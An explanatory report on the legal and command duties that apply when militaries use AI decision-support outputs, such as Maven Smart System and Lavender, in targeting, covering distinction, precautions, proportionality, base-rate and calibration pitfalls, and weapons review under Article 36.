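# Legal and Command Requirements for Using AI-Assisted Outputs in Military Operations

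## How AI outputs enter military decisions

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare information for people who then decide what to do. For example, a program may mark the vehicles in a drone video, translate an intercepted call, propose a building as a target or draft a paragraph of an order. An AI-assisted output is a product that an AI system has wholly or partly made and that goes to staff or a commander. The program is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends while a human decides.

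Militaries have used computerised decision aids for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The tool uses a fixed formula, so the same inputs always give the same answer, and an officer who doubts it can redo the calculation. Current systems rely on statistical patterns found in large amounts of data, and it is often hard to trace how a given input led to a given output. Officers therefore have to check outputs in a different way, and they have to do so more often. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reported for CNN that the US military has used AI more in the 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict, partly to flag potential targets for commanders.

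### Four kinds of output

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) sorts decision-support systems by whether they describe, predict or recommend. One system may do several of these. Large language models have made drafting common enough to list as a fourth task.

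A descriptive output reports what is there, as in object detection in imagery, the standard example, or translation of intercepted speech. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses a tool from the company Primer which, according to its marketing, filters music and non-Russian audio out of intercepted signals, translates the remaining speech into English and condenses it into bullet points. The tool's errors are likely to be language errors. For example, it may make a harmless local expression sound like a threat if the developers trained it on the wrong dialect.

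Predictive outputs estimate something that nobody has observed, such as where enemy troops will move or how many civilians a strike would harm. They include "pattern of life" analysis, which compares a person's routines and contacts with those of known suspects to estimate how likely the person is to be one of them. A reviewer can't check a prediction by looking at an image, as they could check whether a box drawn around a truck contains a truck, so they have to ask about the data and the method.

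Software produces a recommendation when it nominates a target, matches a munition to it or ranks courses of action. The best-known example is the Israel Defense Forces' Lavender system. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. According to Wood and colleagues' summary of that reporting, Lavender combines phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, then flags the people with the highest scores for possible lethal action. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Israel maintains that a human must approve every strike. Lavender makes its recommendations by ranking predictions, so the two categories overlap in practice.

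Drafted outputs include briefings, intelligence summaries and parts of orders. They look the most harmless, but in one respect they are the hardest to check, because a reader of a summary cannot see what it omits. Blanchard and Bruun argue that decision support in general is meant to simplify complex situations, so a design choice can produce a misleading output even when nothing has malfunctioned.

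Because these systems vary, Wood and colleagues conclude that a criticism of one often fails to apply to the next, and that people who regulate or debate "AI" should name the system and the task. A check that works for one system may also not work for another. For example, someone fluent in the dialect can catch a bad translation but may not be able to help check a casualty estimate.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

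An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support by how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. The same error in a decision-support system causes no harm until a person believes the output and acts on it. The extra protection that decision support offers therefore depends on how good that person's judgment is.

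Some equipment can be switched between modes that require a human decision and modes that do not. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. It is harder to tell who is deciding when the system stays in manual mode but the operator gradually scrutinises its selections less before approving them.

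Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* gives an example from interviews that the defence publisher Janes held in May 2026 with representatives of Palantir, a US data-integration company. After a human approves a target, Palantir's software connects the sensor that found it to the weapon that will hit it. In one version, the software sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot need only confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. This counts as decision support because a human acts at both ends of the chain. Yet both could act without examining the target, since the first may approve it because the software has already labelled the object, and the pilot may release the missile because someone has already approved the target. Palantir's UK defence lead told Janes that a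 human stays in the loop and that the system adapts to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within legal bounds. These are a vendor's descriptions, not the record of a combat strike, but they suggest that the amount of human judgment depends more on how the customer sets up and commands the system than on the product.

Blanchard and Bruun call a system a "de facto" autonomous weapon once its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, similarly argue from Israel's reported practice since October 2023 that such tools can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" for the same reason, because it implies that the tools strengthen the human decision-maker. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth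 gave the Senate the Pentagon's opposing position: "AI is not making lethal decisions." That could be true of every step in the Link 16 example, but it doesn't establish how much the humans decided.

### The targeting cycle and the people in it

Targeting means choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) both describe it as a cycle of six phases, which overlap and repeat. This section uses an invented fuel depot as an example to explain the phases.

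In phase one, the commander states objectives and gives targeting guidance on what matters most, what is off limits, and who may approve what. For example, if the aim is to halt an armoured advance, its fuel supply becomes a system worth studying. NATO records these decisions in a targeting annex to the operation plan. The annex also names who holds engagement authority, the power to approve an attack.

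Most of the analysis happens in phase two, target development. Intelligence staff (the J-2, in US and NATO shorthand) and targeting specialists work out how the enemy's fuel system functions, find the depot within it and build a file on the depot, consulting the legal adviser throughout. The operations staff (J-3) then lead validation. In NATO, a Target Validation Board meets under the joint force commander or a delegate, supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board asks whether the target still fits the commander's aims, whether attacking it would comply with the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and against whom force may be used), and whether the sources behind the file are accurate and credible. A valid target goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if limits apply to how or when forces may attack it. Protected places such as hospitals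 belong on a separate no-strike list.

In phase three, the targeting staff compare weapons and other means, estimate damage to civilians and civilian property, and look for ways to reduce it. The commander then approves a prioritised list of targets in phase four. In NATO, that list is a formal order to the air, land and other component commands to engage them. Units plan and carry out the missions in phase five, and staff assess the effects in phase six. If a target such as a depot still works, it may go through the cycle again.

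Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, judge advocates (military lawyers) review proposed targets and identify legal considerations, but the commander makes the final decision to strike. The United States entered a reservation to the NATO text, in which it declined the added requirement for review by a gender adviser and restated that U.S. practice requires intelligence, operations and legal review.

All of this describes deliberate targeting, in which staff plan attacks in advance on targets they know to exist. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or become available during current operations, usually within the running 24-hour period, such as a fuel convoy leaving the depot at dusk. The staff find the target, fix its location, track it, choose a means of attack, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of rigour to both categories but accept that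 staff may know a dynamic target in less detail. They treat it as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for acting. A judge advocate on the operations floor still considers whether the identification is well supported. Attacks on "on-call" targets combine the two categories, because staff plan them deliberately and forces usually carry them out dynamically once the target appears.

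AI-assisted outputs can enter at almost any of these points. Blanchard and Bruun regard their use in setting a commander's overall aims as still mostly an aspiration. They place the actual uses later, in nominating and ranking targets, choosing weapons, tracking, and judging damage. An early output is easy to lose sight of because a detection that an analyst accepts in phase two reaches the commander in phase four as part of a file that also contains other people's work. Dynamic targeting poses a different difficulty, because the software's speed is most attractive there and people have the least time to check its outputs.

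### The Maven Smart System

The main working example is the Maven Smart System, a US military platform that Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to combat forces. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Maven combines data from many sources on one map. In 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources, including drone video, satellite images and radar. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each potential target. A user can confirm or correct the label, select the object and ask what could strike it. The system then proposes and ranks available aircraft or other assets, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike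 and watch its effects from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

A single interface covers identification, weapon choice, execution and assessment in the targeting cycle, and it presents descriptions and recommendations side by side. According to CSIS, language models also let users question documents in ordinary English, help develop courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. In the last of these uses, one model's output becomes another's input. If a vision model mislabels a row of trucks and a language model finds a pattern in the labels, the officer reads a fluent paragraph based on incorrect labels.

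The system's underlying language model can also change while the interface stays the same. That model has so far been Anthropic's Claude, but a 2026 Pentagon designation requires vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic is contesting the designation in court.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It gives figures to support the claim about speed but no error rates to support the claim about rigour. It reports that human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels and that the system lets them do so quickly, but speed does not establish that the validation is good.

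Use of Maven Smart System is growing fast. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. This growth came during a campaign in which Stanley credits Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In October, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO has its own version, which *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) called the alliance's first AI-enabled warfighting command and control system. Developers are also building tools that do more than rank options when a user asks. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described a tool built on software agents, which are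 programs that carry out a chain of steps by themselves, and noted persistent concerns about how to govern them.

### Decisions other than strikes

AI-assisted outputs also inform command decisions other than whom to attack. For example, Wood and colleagues describe how predictive maintenance software can combine engine temperatures, structural loads, weather exposure and past repair records to forecast which parts will fail. If a commander relies on an overconfident forecast to decide how many aircraft can fly on a given day, a ground unit could be left without air cover, even though no target list or validation board was involved. Harper reports that Stanley told a conference the Pentagon is good at the tactical uses of data but much weaker at connecting its supply chains, which he now wants to fix in preparation for wars lasting 90 or 180 days.

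A force that uses AI outputs in its decisions, lethal or not, has to know what law, testing and orders must be in place before the first output reaches a commander. It has to decide who reviews which outputs, when, and with what authority to reject them. It also has to decide how much of this it can settle through orders and a headquarters' own written procedures, without rewriting doctrine, the published guidance on how it conducts operations. This matters partly because doctrine can lag behind the use of AI. The 2018 edition of US joint targeting doctrine replaced one from January 2013, while the number of Maven users doubled between January and September of a single year.

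## What the law of armed conflict asks of a commander who relies on an AI output

The law of armed conflict has no special rules for AI-assisted outputs. It places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever information they use. Most of the written rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, whose text is published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

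By 2023, 177 states had ratified the Protocol, but the United States and some other major military powers had not. Customary law still binds them. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law obliges them to. According to the ICRC, customary rules on the conduct of hostilities exist alongside the Protocol and apply in civil wars as well as wars between states. Of the duties below, the one on doubtful cases is the least settled as customary law.

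| Duty | Protocol I | Does it bind the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish civilians from lawful targets | Articles 48 and 52(2) | Yes, as custom |
| Treat doubtful cases as civilian | Articles 50(1) and 52(3) | Unsettled as custom; the Pentagon has accepted a duty to presume protection since 2023 |
| Verify targets and take other precautions | Article 57 | Yes, as custom |
| Refrain from disproportionate attacks | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Yes, as custom |
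| Make legal advisers available | Article 82 | Yes, as custom in the ICRC's view; the United States does not object to this article |

### Distinction and doubt

Under Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

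An AI label usually covers only part of this. If a vision model marks the fuel depot from the earlier example as "fuel storage", the label identifies the object but doesn't establish that enemy tanks draw fuel there, or that losing the depot would hurt the enemy this week. Similarly, a score may show that a man's phone habits resemble those of known fighters, but the legal question is whether he belongs to an armed force or is now taking a direct part in the fighting. An analyst needs other evidence to answer these questions, and also needs to know what the developers meant by a label such as "hostile", which may be looser than the legal category.

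Labels also go out of date. In *Fighting at Machine Speed* (Articles of War, 2026), Captain Megan Ezekannagha, a US field artillery officer, discusses counterfire, which means shooting back at enemy artillery. An enemy gun is always a military objective, so classifying it legally is easy. But modern guns move soon after firing, so shells fired on the basis of a correct identification can land where the gun used to be.

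When the evidence points both ways, two further rules apply. Under Article 50(1), attackers must consider a person a civilian if there is doubt. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt about whether the enemy is using an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a house or school, for military action, attackers must presume that it is not. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, explain in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the rule on objects leaves out things like vehicles and communications facilities that are not ordinarily devoted solely to civilian purposes. So if a model labels a truck a missile carrier and the analyst is unsure, the presumption in Article 52(3) does not cover the truck, though Article 50 still protects a driver who may be a civilian.

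States disagree about how much doubt should lead a commander to presume that a person or object is civilian. The United Kingdom applies the presumption only when there is "substantial doubt", and Norway's manual calls for weighing the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Until 2023 the US *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon's guide for its own forces, rejected any presumption of civilian status. The revised manual tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, called this a "legal duty" in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, and added that the manual does not necessarily reflect the views of the whole US government.

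Nasu and Watts think the revision goes further than the treaty because it does not limit the presumption to cases of doubt. They also consider it unsettled whether the rule is customary law. In a companion post in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series, a lawyer who had advised on strikes before the change complains that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that advisers must now apply a presumption without being able to say how much certainty overcomes it. A commander looking at a confidence score has the same problem, because no treaty or manual sets a numerical threshold for "doubt".

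AI tools can hide doubt from the commander who has to act on it. If the screen shows a box and a label but not the confidence score, the second most likely label or the age of the image, the commander may feel sure even when the data give strong reasons for doubt. The duty to verify helps because it applies even when no one feels doubtful.

### Verification and other precautions

Article 57 sets out a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, followed by more specific duties. People who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that no special protection covers it. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must select the one expected to endanger civilians least. Attackers must give effective warning of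 attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate. The ICRC's *Precautions in Attack* matches these duties to Rules 15 to 21 of the ICRC's study of customary law. As customary law, they also bind states outside the Protocol.

These duties differ in strength, as the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE notes in *Principle of precautions*. A commander must verify only as far as is feasible, meaning practicable in the circumstances, but the duty to refrain from a disproportionate attack has no such limit. A commander who lacks the time or sensors to estimate harm well may therefore have to call off the strike even after taking every feasible precaution.

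Ezekannagha quotes the US Manual's examples of feasible verification, which include reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information, checking locations against no-strike lists, reviewing approved targets again at reasonable intervals, gathering more information such as a visual identification, and confirming during the attack that the object in the sights is the intended target. Each can be applied to an AI-assisted output. For the depot, a planner would ask which satellite images the model used and when they were taken, compare the coordinates with the no-strike list, and look for evidence from another kind of source that military vehicles still refuel there. If the file has waited four days for approval, someone should review the target again.

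The word "plan" extends the duty to people below the commander. A targeting officer who accepts a detection in phase two and builds a file on it is helping to plan an attack. The duty to cancel is wider still, since the Protocol does not limit it to those who plan or decide on an attack. The pilot in the Link 16 example must therefore still stop if the target turns out to be a school bus, but can do so only if the system shows the pilot enough to recognize the mistake.

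Article 57 also requires planners to consider danger to civilians when they choose a weapon. Maven users compare strike options by time to strike, distance and fuel, which are sensible military criteria but do not measure that danger. If the fastest option is a large bomb and a slower one is a small missile, a planner who takes the top-ranked option without comparing the danger each poses to civilians has skipped a precaution.

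The law accepts that time pressure limits which precautions are feasible. In Ezekannagha's comparison, a battery returning fire that is landing on it may act on incomplete information if its commander judges in good faith, while a headquarters planning strikes in advance must do more because it has time for better checks. But AI can also create time pressure by producing targets faster than people can examine them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force which chooses such a method cannot use the resulting haste as an excuse for skipping precautions. No court ruling settles the point for AI, but the argument fits the legal text well, because a force can slow down its own target nominations, whereas incoming fire is a circumstance imposed by the enemy.

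Maven reportedly helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, roughly 340 a day or one every four minutes. That rate doesn't show that anyone rushed, since many teams work in parallel and may have prepared targets long before the strikes. To judge whether precautions were adequate, an investigator would need to know how many people reviewed the targets and how long each review took.

### Proportionality

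Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage, taken together, would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the attack is judged on what was expected beforehand. A higher civilian death toll than anyone foresaw therefore does not by itself make a strike unlawful, and a strike can be unlawful even if it kills nobody.

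Software can help with the first half of the comparison. It can combine blast models, building types and population data into an estimate such as "four civilian deaths". That estimate may be incomplete, because the rule also covers injuries and damage to property. It must also include harm such as a fuel fire spreading to the clinic next door, which a model of blast effects alone would miss.

The second half of the assessment depends on what the commander is trying to do. If destroying the depot tonight would stop an armoured column, four expected deaths might not be excessive. If the enemy emptied the depot yesterday, the same four deaths almost certainly would be. The Protocol has no formula for converting lives and military gains into a common unit, so a number from a program cannot complete the assessment, however accurate it is. A headquarters may require a general's approval for strikes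 above a certain casualty estimate. That threshold determines who can approve a strike, and a strike below it can still be disproportionate.

Ezekannagha, who is generally optimistic about AI in counterfire, thinks the largest legal risk is that a commander will accept a recommendation that makes the proportionality assessment look already settled. For example, a commander who sees "collateral estimate: acceptable" in green may reasonably suppose that someone has weighed civilian harm against military advantage, even though the program has only compared the estimate with a threshold that staff entered months ago.

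A commander should also consider precautions before assessing proportionality. If attacking at night would reduce expected civilian deaths from four to one with no real military disadvantage, the commander should plan to attack at night. The proportionality assessment should then use the one expected death. A system that estimates casualties for a target and labels them "within limits" without first comparing ways to attack can hide a less harmful option.

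### Access to legal advisers

Article 82 obliges states to ensure that legal advisers are available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on applying the law and on what to teach the troops (quoted in full in Dinstein, *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*, 2021). The ICRC's *Legal advisers in armed forces* (2021) bases this duty on customary law as well as the treaty.

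The article does not give lawyers a veto or require a lawyer to approve each strike. But legal advisers must remain available as the way a force makes decisions changes. Ezekannagha observes that AI gives junior commanders and staff much of the information their seniors used to hold, so more decisions may move down to them. If a brigade's fires cell can now authorise attacks that once went to a higher headquarters, an adviser based only at that headquarters may no longer be at the appropriate level. Advisers also need access to the material behind an output. A lawyer who receives the same one-paragraph summary as the commander can check its legal reasoning but not its facts.

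Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers without publicly citing misconduct and replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. It concludes that this undermined legal oversight of combat. The removals alone do not breach the rule, because they do not prove that any commander went without legal advice. But they could make a junior lawyer less willing to tell a commander that an AI nomination is too weak to act on.

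### The reasonable commander and good faith

Lawyers judge these decisions by asking what a reasonable military commander would have concluded in the same circumstances, with the information reasonably available at the time. The test requires a minimum of competence, so a sincere but foolish belief does not satisfy it. An expert manual on air and missile warfare has a similar rule for doubtful objects, under which an attacker needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that the object has become and remains a military objective. Nasu and Watts prefer this rule to a presumption.

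The US Manual adds that commanders must decide "in good faith and based on the information available to them". Good faith concerns honesty and effort, so a commander who suspects that a tool is unreliable in the local dialect, but avoids asking because the answer might rule out a target, is not acting in good faith. Ezekannagha argues that the duty also requires decision-makers to engage with relevant information they can reach and use, and to learn how their AI systems work. This is one officer's reading, not the Manual's wording. It follows quite naturally, though, because nobody can assess a report without some idea of how its source might be wrong, and commanders have always asked this about human informants.

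In practice, a commander needs to know what data an output draws on, how old the data are, how often the tool has erred under similar conditions, and what evidence there is against the output. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) makes a related argument about intelligence in general, that decision-makers comply better with the law if they understand how analysis works in deciding whether a target is military, weighing proportionality and choosing precautions.

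A bad strike that follows a wrong AI output is not automatically a breach of the law of armed conflict. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, stresses that the duties depend on context, and that military action close to civilians does not by itself prove a failure of precautions. The same reasoning protects a commander who relied sensibly on a tool that then failed, but not one who had no reason to rely on it.

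### What a flag and a score are worth

A hypothetical example shows why the grounds for relying on a tool matter. A force screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 are lawful targets. Its tool correctly flags 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It flags 180 targets and 196 of the 9,800 others, so about 48% of the 376 people flagged are lawful targets.

Most people expect a much higher figure, because the tool sounds good. Its maker could truthfully advertise that it classifies 98% of people correctly (180 targets and 9,604 others, out of 10,000). The trouble is that the others outnumber the targets by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the targets. Statisticians call the proportion of targets in the population the base rate. If only the base rate changes, the same tool gives very different results:

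| Lawful targets among 10,000 people | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 160 | 92% |
| 200 | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| 20 | 18 | about 200 | 8% |

A tool that works well against a column of soldiers may be wrong about more than nine in ten of the people it flags as fighters in a city with few fighters. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be a poor test for another. This can be true even if the software performs the same in both, because the proportion of fighters in the population may differ. Outsiders cannot calculate how often Maven's flags would be wrong without knowing its error rates.

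On many systems, "confidence 0.94" beside a name means only that the model found a stronger match for that person than for someone at 0.90. A commander can read it as a 94% chance that the person is a lawful target only if the developers have checked that about 94 of every 100 people with that score were lawful targets. Engineers call a model that passes this check calibrated.

Calibration holds only for a population like the one in the test. Suppose the developers tested the model on equal numbers of targets and non-targets, and found 94 targets for every 6 non-targets among people scoring 0.94. In the screened population there are 49 non-targets for every target. If the model scores targets and non-targets as it did in the test, there will be 6 × 49, or 294, non-targets for every 94 targets at that score. The screen would still show 0.94, but the chance that the person is a target would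 be 94 out of 388, or about 24%.

Even a well-calibrated score gives only the probability that a person fits the label the developers chose. If that label was "associate of an armed group", a score of 0.94 means a 94% chance that the person is an associate, which may not make them a lawful target. The score also doesn't show who else is in the house, what the military would gain from an attack, or whether the person has surrendered since the data came in.

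Independent verification makes a nomination much more likely to be correct. Suppose an analyst checks all 376 flagged people against a different kind of source, and the check confirms 90% of the real targets and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. That leaves 162 real targets and about 10 people flagged in error, so 94% of the confirmed nominations are correct. But the check also discards 18 real targets, on top of the 20 that the tool missed.

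The gain depends on the analyst's check being independent. An analyst who reviews the same phone records the tool used will often be misled by the same patterns. If the analyst wrongly confirms half of the false flags instead of 5%, 98 innocent people stay on the list and only 62% of confirmed nominations are correct. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* describes a real error of this general kind. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children, after observers mistook the water jugs he was loading into his car for explosives. The Pentagon's inspector general cited confirmation bias. No public evidence shows that an algorithm picked out the car. Still, a call to the man's employer might have helped much more than having a second person watch the same video expecting a car bomb.

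In the first example, the flag alone leaves a slightly better than even chance that the person is not a lawful target. That counts as doubt under every standard above, including Britain's "substantial doubt", so an attack based on the flag alone would be unlawful. The answer is less clear after the independent check. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single level at which an attacker is "certain enough" because it does not match how targeting works in practice. On that view, a 94% probability might justify attacking a man setting up a mortar, but might not justify attacking a man asleep at home who could be kept under surveillance for another day. The 10 people still on the list by mistake are also a reason to look at each file separately, since an average doesn't show which files are weak.

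### Whether the law requires a human to judge

Some lawyers conclude from these rules that only a human may make the judgments. The argument has four premises:

1. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and only people and the states they serve can hold legal duties.
2. The duties call for evaluation. "Excessive", "feasible" and "doubt" have no fixed values, so someone must apply them to the situation.
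3. The law tests that evaluation by good faith and by the reasonable commander, and software can neither act in good faith nor be a commander.
4. Someone who adopts an output without the means to question it has not made an evaluation.

These requirements mean that a person must make the judgments and that an AI output may only inform them. Human Rights Watch takes a similar position, arguing that the law assumes a decision-maker who can exercise real judgment, with the necessary training, information, time and procedures, and that a statistical inference cannot replace a legal assessment.

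Lawyers on the other side reply that the treaty doesn't specify who or what must do the analysis. It prohibits certain attacks and requires certain steps before the others. On the first premise, they argue that a commander can hold a duty without performing every part of it. Commanders have long relied on staff, range tables and radar without breaking the law. On the second, they reply that software's poor handling of context is a current technical limitation, and a future system might verify targets or estimate harm better than a tired officer. If it did, insisting on the officer could lead to more civilian deaths. The third premise can support their side instead, because a court can judge whether it was reasonable for the commander to trust the system. States have also disagreed for years, in UN talks on autonomous weapons, about whether existing law requires human involvement in selecting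 and engaging targets, so it is hard to claim that they have all accepted such a rule.

The reply is persuasive that a machine may do the calculations, since nothing in Article 57 prevents one from counting vehicles or modelling a blast. It is much weaker against the fourth premise, which is the one that matters for decision support, where a human decides by definition. A commander can reasonably trust a system only if there are grounds for trusting it with this task, in this place, against this enemy. So both sides would fault an officer who approves nominations from a tool whose error rate nobody has measured. They disagree about tools backed by excellent evidence. On the first view a person must still weigh each attack, while on the second the evidence could be enough for some tasks.

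What the law requires of a commander probably differs by task. Recognising a type of tank is a question of fact that developers can test thousands of times, and a commander who has seen good results has little reason to repeat the work. Proportionality depends on a target's value to a plan that may have changed that day, and software can account for the change only if someone enters it, so human judgment is much harder to replace. Ezekannagha offers a useful practical test. If operators cannot edit or override the fire command that a system generates, the system is in effect making the legal determination, even though a human formally authorises the shot.

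### Whether ignoring a good tool could be unlawful

A commander could also be accused of breaching the duty of precaution by not using AI. If attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify a target, then declining to use a reliable, available tool that would help looks like a failure to take a feasible step. Ezekannagha raises this as an open question about good faith. In her view, the law does not oblige a military to adopt any particular technology, but it is less clear what happens once a military has fielded one and a commander fails to understand or use it.

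Whether a commander must use an AI tool depends largely on what the tool does. He breaches no precaution by ignoring a program that finds more targets, because the law never obliges anyone to attack, and Article 57 begins to apply only when he plans a strike. But he may have to use a program that detects civilians. Suppose it can mark people on foot in live video of the depot, a trained operator is free, and the scan takes a minute. If the commander skips the scan for no reason and the strike kills a repair crew, he will struggle to show that he did everything feasible. His position is worse if the program has already marked the crew and he dismisses the warning without looking, because the information was available to him and he failed to assess it in good faith.

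Even then, the complaint depends on several facts. The tool must be working and available to that unit, since a system still on trial in another command is not a feasible option. There must also be evidence that it improves verification under local conditions, because a good reputation can easily mislead, as the base-rate example shows. Other checks might have worked equally well. An officer who sends a drone for a close look instead of running the program has taken a precaution, quite possibly a better one. Commanders who must consider an output are never obliged to accept it.

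Just Security's contributors extend the argument from using tools to testing them. They note that the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers or protective emblems such as the red cross, and they call this a plain failure to take feasible precautions. They propose pass-or-fail tests in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present. The tests sound practicable, and a state should include them in its checks before it fields a system. But the claim that the missing requirement is itself a failure to take precautions goes somewhat too far legally. It relies partly on Article 57, which does not bind the United States, and partly on customary rules that do. The duty to take precautions applies to attacks, so using an untested algorithm does not make a strike unlawful if the planners found the emblem by other means. They have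 more to check, however, because they cannot treat the algorithm's failure to flag an emblem as evidence that there is none.

The text on precautions doesn't support a general duty to use AI. If it did, a state could be violating the law by following Human Rights Watch's call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. A state may decide that it lacks the evidence to trust a tool and keep it out of its headquarters. The harder case is a state that has the evidence, has given its units a tool that spots civilians better than they can, and then lets a commander turn it off to save time.

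## Legal review of decision-support tools before use and after updates

A commander can rarely find out alone how often a tool is wrong, so engineers have to test it and lawyers have to examine it before it reaches the headquarters. The main treaty rule on the legal examination is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a legal review. It is one of the few duties in the law of armed conflict that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

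A state must keep an item out of service if every use of it would be unlawful, but can field it with conditions if only some uses would be. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers could approve it and give commanders a checklist that limits its use to the conditions it can handle. They could also write the limits into the rules of engagement or operating procedures, where commanders are more likely to see them.

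Under the Protocol, each state chooses its own review procedure. The reviewer can be a standing committee, a single official, or even a commander with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could review complex AI, because the engineers who understand the system are usually elsewhere. A state that buys a system must also do its own review rather than rely on the maker's assurances or another state's findings. Britain does this even for equipment that another country's forces already use. So if Article 36 covers the Maven Smart System, a party to the Protocol that buys it needs its own review, even if the Pentagon has examined it thoroughly.

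Article 36 binds every party to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel, which are not parties, review weapons as a matter of policy. The United States has stated that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means, but does not call them a customary duty. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes the duty as arguably customary and therefore binding on all states. The small number of states known to conduct reviews weakens that position, since custom depends on what states do.

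A better argument for a duty on states outside the Protocol rests on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which the United States and Israel have both ratified. It obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict, and the ICRC infers from this a duty to review new weapons. Buchan agrees, but thinks this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36 because it requires a check only before fielding, and only against the law of armed conflict. Under Article 36, review starts when the state first studies the item and must cover all the international law that binds the state, including human rights rules on privacy that a mass-surveillance tool might breach.

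### Whether advisory software counts

The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". A new missile clearly needs a review, but it is much less clear whether a program that proposes buildings for an analyst to consider does.

One argument against reviewing advisory software is that it has no harmful effect of its own. US policy comes closest to this view. The United States reviews "weapons or weapons systems" but not other means and methods of warfare, and a US Army definition from 1979 limits a weapon system to components "having a direct injuring or damaging effect". A practical objection is that weather forecasts and spreadsheets also inform attacks, and lawyers who had to review all of them would have less time for the systems that matter.

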